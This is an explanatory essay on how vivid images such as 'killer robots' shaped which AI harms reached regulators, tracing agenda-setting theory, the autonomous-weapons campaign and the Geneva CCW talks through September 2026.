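# How vivid images of AI danger shaped what regulators chose to govern

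## How a risk gets onto a regulator's agenda

Much of the public argument about regulating artificial intelligence (AI) has focused on three vivid images of what the technology might do. One is the "killer robot", a weapon that selects and attacks people without a human decision. Another is the racist algorithm, software that works worse for some racial groups than for others. The most recent to reach heads of government is human extinction caused by machines more capable than their makers. Campaigners, journalists and scientists spread these images, and since the mid-2010s all three have reached treaty talks, statutes or summit declarations.

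Governments have paid less attention to some closely related harms. Software can propose targets that soldiers approve in a hurry, or mistakenly cut off welfare payments to people of every race. One explanation is that lawmakers governed the dangers they could picture and neglected the rest. There are also more ordinary explanations: states protect their own arsenals, companies lobby, experts listen mainly to other experts, and a negotiating body can discuss only what its mandate covers. Distinguishing these explanations requires tools from political scientists, who have asked since at least the 1950s why officials take up some problems and leave others alone.

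### Agendas, frames and causal stories

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems and not others get official attention. In the best-known study of it, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential campaign to name the most important issues of the day, and compared the answers with the previous month's news. They reported in 1972 that the voters' priorities closely matched the order of prominence in the coverage. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs later counted more than 300 studies of the effect. Most comparisons yielded a correlation of +0.50 or better between the two rankings, where +1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The correlations varied from +0.39 in a Japanese mayoral election to +0.90 between residents of Pamplona and their main local newspaper.

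A correlation between news coverage and public priorities doesn't show which influences the other, since editors also print what they think readers care about. Experiments help establish the direction. When Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed people news broadcasts heavy on one subject, such as inflation or defence, those viewers gave the president's record on that subject more weight when judging his overall performance. McCombs illustrates the limits of coverage with the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which dominated the news without persuading most Americans to judge the president's performance by it. He argues that people take their cues from the news when a subject seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it, a combination known as "need for orientation". The correlation between people's priorities and those of newspapers was +0.29 among people with a low need for orientation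 and +0.68 among those with a high need. Media influence should therefore be strong for a new technology that few people understand, provided people think it concerns them.

The way people describe a problem also affects what they do about it. A frame presents an issue by selecting a cause, a victim and a remedy. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", so as to promote a particular problem definition, causal diagnosis, moral judgement or treatment. In his example, American reporters during the cold war presented distant civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended US support for the other side.

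Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. Other subjects faced the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of these subjects chose the certain option.

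That experiment held the facts fixed and changed the words. Political frames usually change which facts people hear, so the result applies to them only loosely. Entman's account of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War is closer to regulation, and it shows how a remedy can drop out of a debate without anyone arguing against it. American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or to try sanctions first, with war likely later. They did not argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news, the idea won few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it.

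Deborah Stone's work concerns how frames assign blame. In a 1989 article on "causal stories" in Political Science Quarterly, she argued that a bad condition becomes a political problem once people see it as something that human action caused and could change. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter based on her later work, lists four kinds of story: accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. Suppose a hiring program rejects most older applicants. The same harm would call for a different response under each story. If the cause was a freak fault (accidental), there is nobody to regulate. If the employer wanted a younger workforce (intentional), the case belongs under discrimination law. If the program correctly applied a rule somebody wrote into it (mechanical), a regulator would look at the design. If nobody foresaw what the training data would do (inadvertent), the natural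 remedy is a duty to test.

### What politics leaves out

Schattschneider (1957) made the classic statement about how issues get left off the agenda in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, where he said that "organization is the mobilization of bias". Every organisation has rules, members and a remit that make some quarrels easy to pursue and others nearly impossible. He restated the point in a book three years later, writing that politics organises some issues in and others out.

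The address describes two ways this happens. First, those in charge can provide no arena for a conflict, or no public agency with the power to act on it. Schattschneider thought the frustrations of life in large American cities went unanswered because no institutions existed to act on them. Second, a more intense conflict can push aside a weaker one. He thought the greatest hazard to any cause was a bigger and perhaps irrelevant issue that captured the public's attention and loyalty, rather than a frontal attack by opponents. He offered this as a point of view, which he said cannot be proved. The two routes call for different evidence. If there was no arena, the explanation lies in the rules of the forum, and a vivid image may have had nothing to do with it.

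### Images and venues: US nuclear power

The American political scientists Baumgartner and Jones (1991) combined frames and forums in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their 1993 book. It opened with nuclear power, which Americans in 1955 expected to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later they were just as sure that it was dangerous. Baumgartner and Jones explained this change through policy images and venues. A policy image is the widely shared picture of an issue, part fact and part feeling, on which policymakers act. A venue is the body that decides an issue, with its own mandate and voting rules.

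In the 1950s a small group ran civilian nuclear policy: the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, a joint committee of Congress, the electricity companies and the reactor manufacturers. While nuclear power had a favourable image of cheap electricity and technical progress, outsiders had little reason to interfere. Then doubts about safety spread, some of them from the commission's own scientists, and opponents took those doubts to local licensing proceedings, state governments, other congressional committees and the courts. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to weigh environmental effects properly before it licensed a plant. Criticism in each new venue led to critical news coverage, which gave more officials a reason to step in. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

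In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) called this kind of ending "subsystem collapse", a change of organisation that lets interests unfriendly to an industry intrude on its policy in critical ways. They argued that a change of venue can reverse policy dramatically. In the nuclear case, American utilities placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people now picture when they think of the industry's decline.

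Money is a rival explanation for why utilities stopped ordering reactors. Reactors became very expensive in these years and growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil shock, so a utility with no fear of radiation might also have stopped ordering. The two explanations overlap, because some of the expense came from delays and safety requirements that followed from the wider political fight. Image and venue explain well why the commission lost control of its subject, but they explain the drop in orders less well.

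### Why some harms travel better than others

Some harms are much easier to campaign on than others. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink found that international activist networks organise most effectively around two kinds of issue. One is bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short and clear causal chain shows who is responsible. The other is legal equality of opportunity. A guard torturing a prisoner is an example of the first. Poverty caused by debt, trade terms and bad government may kill more people, but campaigners can't name a single culprit.

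A robot that shoots a civilian also fits the pattern, as does a program that denies someone a job because of race. Extinction fits badly because, although the harm is bodily, the chain of events that leads to it is long, disputed and hypothetical. If warnings about extinction still reached prime ministers, fitting the pattern cannot be the only thing that matters.

A risk may get onto a regulator's agenda partly because of how beliefs spread. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) links this heuristic to two social processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt the belief that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people repeat the dominant belief, or keep quiet about their doubts,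 because they want approval. An availability cascade combines the two processes, and each repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind and therefore more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. "Availability entrepreneurs" are people who understand this process and try to start it, for selfish or unselfish reasons.

The main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls that the Hooker Chemical Company filled with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953. The company covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were later built there. The canal overflowed in 1976, and in 1978 newspaper stories alarmed a resident, Lois Gibbs, who went door to door with a petition and became president of the homeowners' association. Her group later took a child's coffin and an adult's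 coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. The local health department responded with studies that found no evidence of leukaemia, but it gave residents the numbers without explaining them, which calmed nobody. The state health commissioner published a report with the words "Public Health Time Bomb" in its title. The governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. People who questioned the evidence of illness risked being labelled accessories to a cover-up.

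In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein consider the episode a costly error, since later health studies found no abnormal trends among the residents, but they grant that such campaigns often do good by forcing debate on problems that people had long put up with. The federal Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting a law on contaminated sites before the publicity of 1978, so the scare did not give officials the idea, but Kuran and Sunstein think it was crucial to the law's passage.

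In *Precautions against What*, Sunstein (2005) used the availability heuristic to help explain why nations fear different things. Some risks stand out whatever their actual size. He added that precautions create hazards of their own, so a government that guards against a prominent risk may still leave people exposed to another.

### Omission, displacement and a test

In a 1987 study by the Environmental Protection Agency, Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, above indoor air pollution, pesticides and the thinning ozone layer. Indoor air pollution may never have had much attention, so the ranking does not show that waste sites drew attention away from it.

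Omission means that a harm is missing from a rule or an agenda. Displacement means that a harm lost official attention because another harm gained it. Showing displacement requires comparing hearings held, staff assigned or money spent before and after the change, and some reason to connect the loss to the gain. Suppose a committee gives four of its ten yearly sessions to workplace surveillance. If surveillance drops to one session after a new scare, it is fair to suspect displacement. If the committee instead adds three sessions for the new subject and keeps all the old ones, nothing has been displaced. Whether the total amount of attention is fixed, so that one issue can gain only if another loses, is an empirical question.

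It also matters whom the image affected. Agenda-setting research mostly measures effects on the public, which polls can detect. An image may instead influence officials directly, or journalists, who choose it because it makes a story, or campaigners, who choose it because they expect it to succeed. The power of well-connected organisations to adopt or refuse an issue is known as agenda vetting. An image can affect these groups differently. Most Americans declined to judge Bill Clinton's presidency by the Lewinsky affair, but the House of Representatives impeached him over it anyway. Explaining why a treaty or statute covers one harm and omits another therefore requires drafts, minutes and speeches as well as surveys.

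Four questions put the claim that an image kept a harm out of the rules to the test:

1. Did people in or around the venue know of the harm at the time?
2. Did someone propose to cover it, and does the record show a refusal?
3. Did those who refused rely on the image in giving their reasons?
4. Would interests, the venue's mandate or timing explain the omission equally well?

Asking whether anyone knew of a harm at the time guards against hindsight, since nobody can neglect a harm that nobody has noticed. Requiring a recorded refusal is stricter and will miss some real cases. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, argued that power often works by "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues", through manipulation of a community's values, myths and procedures. They also discussed what the political theorist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated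 reactions. A president who sends Congress only bills that it will like may see them all pass, whether or not he has power over Congress. In the same way, campaigners who expect a refusal may never ask, so there will be no refusal in the minutes. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that the idea of a "nondecision" fails to separate covert control by particular people from the general bias of a system. A written proposal and refusal make that separation easier. Without them, the case that an image shaped the agenda is weaker but can still be made.

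Stated reasons can also mislead. A delegate might reject a rule on target-recommendation software because a human still fires the weapon and the talks are about machines that act alone. That argument draws on the image of the killer robot, but a government that owns such software would have reason to make it regardless of the image. The best way to separate the two explanations is by comparison, for example between two venues that have different mandates but encounter the same image, or within one venue before and after the image took hold. If a rival explanation fits the evidence equally well, the influence of the image remains unproven.

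Nuclear power again offers an earlier case for comparison. *Agenda Setting and "Nondecisionmaking"* (1986) examined how to take old plants out of service, a far less dramatic problem than a meltdown, using regulators' documents, a survey of utilities and visits to closed plants. Regulators clearly knew of the problem, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not adopt general rules on decommissioning until 1988. Timing explains the delay at least as well as the idea that images of exploding reactors drew attention away from obsolete ones. American reactors had licences of up to forty years, so for most large plants the work was decades away.

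## How autonomous weapons became "killer robots"

By 2004 a few scholars had called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but the campaign against these weapons grew out of warnings by Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. In August 2007, after the first armed battlefield robots arrived in Iraq, he wrote in the Guardian that armies were about to leave decisions about killing to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007) reported that he wanted international legislation and a code of ethics for autonomous robots.

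Sharkey was also a judge on the BBC's Robot Wars, a television contest between fighting machines, and some reporters treated his warnings as entertainment too. In February 2008 he told the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, that robots might soon replace suicide bombers. The Register's *AI prof* (2008) mocked the warning, announcing the "ATTACK OF THE ROBOT TERRORISTS" and telling readers to flee.

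Sharkey supplied some of the drama himself. Times Higher Education's profile of him, *Danger, danger* (2009), mentioned his article "March of the killer robots". He said he courted the press because armed forces had begun to use unmanned vehicles to kill as well as to watch. His underlying argument was that a robot probably could not tell friend from foe in the smoke of battle, since computers still could not pick out a cow in a barnyard scene. In Scientific American he proposed a global ban on autonomous weapons until they could comply with the laws of war.

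### Turned down as science fiction

In 2009 Sharkey and three other academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They sought help from the non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that had campaigned successfully against landmines and cluster munitions (bombs that scatter many smaller explosives). Two organisations were particularly influential in this field: Human Rights Watch, based in New York, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war. Both declined at first and, according to *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), dismissed the issue as "too science-fiction".

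That account of the refusals comes from Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist who had followed the subject since 2007. In *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), named after the hostile computer network in the Terminator films, she wrote that NGOs turned the scientists down precisely because of the hype, worried that critics would accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears.

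In 2008 Richard Moyes, a campaigner at the British group Landmine Action, said that "humans, not sensors, should make targeting decisions", and Engadget's *British group campaigns against autonomous death-bots* reported that the group wanted a ban. But Moyes found little support among his colleagues, and in the spring of 2011 no NGO had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda.

These refusals nearly meet the test for showing that an image kept a harm off an agenda. The NGOs knew of the problem, the scientists had asked them to take it up, and the NGOs cited the image as their reason for refusing. But their workload might explain the refusals equally well. Many of the same organisations were busy with cluster munitions until the treaty banning them came into force in August 2010, and an overworked campaigner might have found "science fiction" a convenient excuse. Still, autonomous weapons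 themselves seem to be the first issue that the killer-robot image held back.

### Human Rights Watch takes up the issue

Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the ICRC, discussed autonomous weapons in a speech in San Remo in September 2011. The next month the subject appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch. Mary Wareham of its arms division told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the memo went around the office for about a year "with no particular urgency". Moyes had meanwhile left his job and founded the NGO Article 36 with Thomas Nash, a colleague from the cluster munitions campaign. Article 36 publicly called for a ban in March 2012 (Carpenter gives April). On 17 November 2012 representatives of seven NGOs, including Human Rights Watch and Article 36, met in New York and agreed to form a coalition.

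Two days later, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published the 50-page report *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. In its announcement, Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Its main argument was legal. It said a machine could not adequately distinguish soldiers from civilians or judge whether the civilian harm from an attack outweighed the military advantage, and that a court would struggle to hold a commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible if a robot killed unlawfully. It added that robots would feel no compassion for their victims and that governments might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk.

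The two organisations acknowledged that such weapons did not yet exist, and said many experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. Most militaries said that humans would keep some oversight for the immediate future, but the organisations called the effectiveness of that oversight "questionable". So Human Rights Watch knew in 2012 that a person might control a weapon in name only, though it asked for a treaty on fully autonomous weapons.

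The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London on 23 April 2013. A friendly human-shaped robot called David Wreckham crossed Parliament Square, handing out bumper stickers. One of the campaign's leaders was Jody Williams, who had won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. Nash asked the British government to require "meaningful human control over every individual attack", according to International Business Times UK's *Rage Against The Machines*. Governments responded that November, when 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts in Geneva the following May under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*.

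### Gatekeepers or careers?

Carpenter explains the change as a result of agenda vetting. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, 2011) compared landmines and blinding lasers, which treaties already restricted, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which campaigners were largely ignoring. It attributed much of the difference to choices made inside the best-connected organisations. On the day *Losing Humanity* appeared, Carpenter predicted on the blog Duck of Minerva that killer robots would move to the centre of the disarmament agenda. She thought the prominence of a weapons campaign depended more on whether Human Rights Watch and the ICRC were involved than on anything else.

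Her prediction was right. She later wrote in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that nine well-known organisations joined the new campaign's steering committee within a month, and that 30 NGOs attended a conference in London before the launch.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think Carpenter overstates the power of gatekeepers. They studied six disarmament campaigns, starting with landmines, by interviewing campaigners, tracing their careers and mapping the links between their organisations' websites. The same few people kept reappearing, often with new employers. When the killer-robots campaign launched, seven of the eight organisations on its steering committee had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who had been.

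On this account, professional campaigners whose work on one weapon is ending look for another that suits their skills. They also compete to be early, because the founders of a coalition choose its aims and decide who else may join. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that Human Rights Watch moved in 2012 because Article 36 had moved first. They don't think Kellenberger's speech can explain the change. He said that whether automated systems could obey the law would depend on their sensors and programming, and he asked his audience to consider that such systems might spare civilians.

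The theory could also explain why the campaign demanded a ban. Regulating degrees of autonomy would have required the technical knowledge of Sharkey's committee, while Human Rights Watch had years of experience arguing for bans on humanitarian grounds. "What we do is humanitarian disarmament," Wareham told the researchers. However, the campaign and the scientists probably differed less than this suggests, since Sharkey had also proposed a ban, but only until the machines could comply with the law.

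Neither explanation is enough by itself. Moyes called for a ban in 2008 and Sharkey's committee lobbied from 2009, yet no coalition formed until Human Rights Watch joined, as Carpenter would expect. The evidence that a rival prompted Human Rights Watch to act rests mostly on timing, which is ambiguous. The group's planning memo came a month after Kellenberger's speech and five months before Article 36's call, so its interest did not begin with the competition.

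Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also expect campaigns to start when an earlier one ends and frees staff and money. But in 2013 these NGOs were already running campaigns on nuclear weapons and on explosive weapons in towns. The researchers reply that competition can make NGOs launch too early, but a theory that allows for both cases is hard to refute. The gatekeeper account explains well why interest in the issue grew quickly once Human Rights Watch adopted it, and professional rivalry may explain why the organization acted that year. Neither explanation depends on the image of the killer robot, which until then had mostly put campaigners off.

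### Weapons with less pull

Carpenter found that in 2009 none of explosive weapons, depleted uranium and autonomous weapons was a prominent issue for humanitarian disarmament groups. The neglect of explosive weapons is striking because bombs and shells had killed many civilians in Iraqi towns, and the UN Secretary-General raised the problem that May. Moyes struggled to interest his employer in explosive weapons too. He and Nash then helped build the International Network on Explosive Weapons, which began in March 2011, two years before the killer-robots campaign. Concern about killer robots therefore did not keep explosive weapons off the NGOs' agenda.

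Campaigning against killer robots may later have taken money and attention from work on explosive weapons. Laura Boillot of Article 36 told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen in 2017 that running three weapons campaigns in parallel had caused "a scarcity of resources". Boillot knew the work well, but her account includes no budget figures, and the nuclear campaign was competing for the same funds. She also named explosive weapons and a nuclear ban as her organisation's top concerns that year. Her account is therefore weak evidence that killer robots displaced other work.

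Restricting depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells, had little support even before the killer-robots campaign began, so the issue seems to have been left out rather than displaced by that campaign. In World Politics Review, Carpenter asked why campaigners had chosen weapons that did not yet exist over these munitions, which critics blamed for illness among thousands of people in war zones. She again pointed to the preferences of leading organisations.

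The campaign deliberately distinguished drones from autonomous weapons, which critics had often treated as one issue. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch separated fully autonomous weapons from those that people direct or supervise, and concentrated on the fully autonomous ones. Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that this distinction sharpened the argument, as did the report's emphasis on protecting civilians, the concern most likely to persuade military lawyers. The proposed ban did not cover remotely piloted drones, although Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* pointed out that they often killed civilians.

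Human Rights Watch had criticised drone killings at length elsewhere. It left drones out of this campaign because it objected only to how governments used them, whereas it objected to autonomous weapons as such. A reader who commented on Carpenter's post thought a treaty should restrict drones too, so people had considered the alternative at the time. The frame excluded a known harm, but the choice also followed from a legal strategy of banning types of weapon.

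### The label and the press

Wareham credited Williams with coining the term "killer robots". Williams may have chosen it for the campaign, but The Register had used it in 2008 and Sharkey had used it in a headline by 2009. Journalists had been illustrating stories about military robots with references to Terminator and the television series Battlestar Galactica since at least 2007. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter attributed most of the science-fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers.

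Campaigners tried to keep some distance from the Terminator image. In the Guardian column *America's mindless killer robots must be stopped*, Sharkey (2012) assured readers that there was "not even a whiff of Skynet" in the Human Rights Watch report. The campaign's logo showed gears and crosshairs, and Wareham said its first press release explained that the campaign was not talking about the Terminator. But the campaign had put "killer robots" in its name. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament work, defended that choice to Carpenter with a line from Game of Thrones: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor."

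When talks on autonomous weapons opened in Geneva in May 2014, news outlets covered them with science fiction imagery. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from Robocop. Reuters used a similar headline and a picture from The Terminator, and Mashable said the "robopocalypse" might be coming. Good Authority published Carpenter's collection of these examples.

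The name probably helped attract coverage. Campaigners told Carpenter that they had always meant it mainly for the media, and she thought it had worked. The phrase appeared in headlines from the BBC, Agence France-Presse and Sky News in the spring of 2013, according to a list of press reports kept by Mines Action Canada, a coalition member. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on public opinion, because nobody seems to have tested whether the same editors would have ignored a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons".

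### What the label did to public opinion

Critics accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of using its name to frighten people. Carpenter tested this in 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on Duck of Minerva. In the first question, half the sample read a dry military description of autonomous "weapons" and the other half read about "lethal robots". The second question, about a campaign to ban such weapons, used the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" for half the respondents and the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" for the rest.

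The wording made almost no difference. A majority opposed the weapons under either description, and a majority supported a campaign to ban them. Nearly 40 per cent of all respondents were strongly opposed. The small differences between the groups were within the margin of error, since chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points with 500 people in each group. The survey is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

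Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller analysis in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority. They had asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have on-screen killer robots in mind, and half answered it afterwards. Neither the label nor the order of the questions significantly affected views in the sample as a whole.

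People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. This does not prove films changed their minds, since enthusiasts may differ from other people in other ways. The sample's size and design match Carpenter's description of her 2013 survey, so the two analyses probably should not count as independent confirmations. Together they suggest that the public disliked the idea of machines choosing whom to kill, whatever campaigners called the weapons.

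Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how firm that dislike was. In an experiment published in 2016, he asked a version of Carpenter's question but told some respondents, for example, that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Among respondents given no such information, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary.

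The result mattered legally because Human Rights Watch had invoked the Martens clause, a provision of the 1899 Hague Convention that refers to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated this standard. On Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that he had asked leading questions and tested only the weapons' advantages, leaving out civilian deaths and malfunctions. She also argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, which may differ from what they will accept when their own soldiers are in danger.

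Horowitz replied that he had set out to test whether context changed opinions, not to measure the public conscience. He noted that he had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others. He conceded that he had not told any that they were less effective, because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them to begin with. He used a convenience sample, so his percentages are a poor guide to national opinion. But the dispute does not undermine his main result, which is consistent with Carpenter's. Opinions hardly changed when the weapon was given a different name, but they did change when people were told that it would save their own side's soldiers.

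### What landmines and lasers had that robots lacked

Public opposition does not by itself produce a treaty. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the campaign with two earlier successes, the bans on anti-personnel landmines and blinding laser weapons, to see what might. Sauer writes as a sympathetic critic, since he belongs to the committee that Sharkey helped to found.

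In the early 1990s most governments regarded landmines as ordinary, useful weapons. The ICRC and several NGOs collected field hospital figures on mine injuries and published photographs of people who had lost limbs, so the public could see who the statistics described. Campaigners could then also cite the cost of clearing fields and caring for survivors, and studies that questioned how much mines helped armies win. The pictures could also mislead. Rosert and Sauer note that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary.

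A photograph of a mine victim, unlike a still from The Terminator, shows a harm that has already happened and identifies the weapon that caused it. Earlier campaigns worked with victims, but Boillot said, "We can't do that with killer robots because these weapons haven't been used." Even if they were used, there would be no characteristic injury like a missing leg. Autonomous and remotely piloted drones might look identical and cause identical injuries.

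Blinding lasers complicate the comparison because states banned them in 1995 without victims to point to. Diplomats had first discussed them in the 1970s among several "future weapons", when they seemed less urgent than napalm. Advocates later treated them separately and talked about blindness, which people could easily imagine and which gas had caused in the First World War. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and relied on persuading governments rather than shaming them. An image can therefore support a ban before there are victims, though it seems to help if the injury is familiar.

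Other differences could also explain the outcomes. Canada led the landmine negotiations and took them to a forum where two-thirds of the participating states could decide. The killer-robots campaign had no government willing to take a similar role. The laser ban was easier for armies to accept because it was narrow. The United States and Britain insisted that it cover only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and it left out accidental injuries. Rosert and Sauer say their comparison cannot rank these factors.

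Rosert and Sauer called the term "killer robots" a double-edged sword. It immediately conveys a threat and attracts media interest, but it also makes the weapons sound futuristic, which lets opponents dismiss talks as premature. Yet Rosert and Sauer pointed out that at least one weapon in service, a loitering munition called Harpy, already selected and attacked targets without human intervention. They recommended putting less emphasis on whether robots could tell civilians from soldiers, since engineers might solve that problem, and more on the affront to human dignity when a machine decides to kill.

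### Science fiction as an obstacle

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed campaign events. She found that science fiction can hinder policy as well as enable it. Films made the subject recognisable, but fear of ridicule had delayed the campaign, and opponents kept exploiting the association with science fiction.

According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned Robocop or the Terminator on the floor of the 2014 meeting. The references came from speakers who wanted to portray the campaign as hype. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy opened his slides with a picture from Terminator 2 and promised to be "objective" rather than demonise the weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thought autonomous weapons might reduce civilian deaths, accused the coalition of relying on "pathos".

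In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that supported the aims of the campaign against autonomous weapons without formally belonging to it, led the production of the film *Slaughterbots*, with advice from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In the film, swarms of cheap miniature drones use facial recognition to find and assassinate political opponents. It gave opponents of autonomous weapons visible victims and a plain account of how the weapons kill, both of which the landmine campaign had found in hospitals, although the film's victims were fictional.

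Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, responded to the film in "Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'", an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Its introduction, as quoted on the scholarly mailing list Humanist, called the film's future terrifying but "very much science fiction". Sharkey's committee had met the same objection in 2009. The film's makers replied in the same magazine in 2018 that lethal autonomous weapons "are not science fiction" and posed a real threat to human security.

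## What the Geneva weapons talks covered and left out

In May 2014, governments met in Geneva to discuss killer robots under the CCW, a 1980 UN convention with a narrow remit. The convention regulates particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. It applies only in armed conflict, and its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. By the end of 2026, they had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and some non-binding principles for their use, but had not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

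### Twelve years of talks

Governments held three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, where they heard expert presentations but did not draft rules. In December 2016, the convention's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all parties. Its subject was "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", which covers a wide range of technologies, but only as they relate to autonomous weapons.

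In 2019 the group agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles, which did not define an autonomous weapon. The group affirmed that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) applied in full and that humans remained responsible for decisions to use these weapons. One principle was that governments should not "anthropomorphize" the technology when making policy, which looks like a reply to the humanoid robots in the press coverage.

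Many states wanted the next Review Conference, in December 2021, to open treaty negotiations, but Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and the existing talks continued instead. In May 2023 the experts concluded that states should limit the types of targets these weapons attack and how long and how widely they operate, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. That November the parties gave the group a more specific mandate, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty or voluntary guidelines, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same text.

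Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, kept revising a draft known as the "rolling text" during the talks. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from this draft. A year later more than 70 were ready, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) dates most of the increase to one week in March 2026, when a group of African states joined. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

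### The cuts of September 2026

In den Bosch presented a revised draft on 3 September 2026, with a day and a half of the group's last session left. He had removed a paragraph from the December version under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Switzerland warned that diluting the text any further would endanger the whole package.

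The next day, American and Russian diplomats weakened the document over nearly 15 hours of revisions, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack. They also removed a provision on ethical considerations. The cameras were off and observers had to leave the room. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) quotes the Post's description of smaller delegations "left dizzied" by the speed of the changes.

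Human Rights Watch listed further losses. The final report no longer referred to the design and development of the weapons, or to explainability and traceability, which help investigators work out how a system reached a decision and who is responsible for it. It also narrowed the relevant law from international law to international humanitarian law. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the result a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

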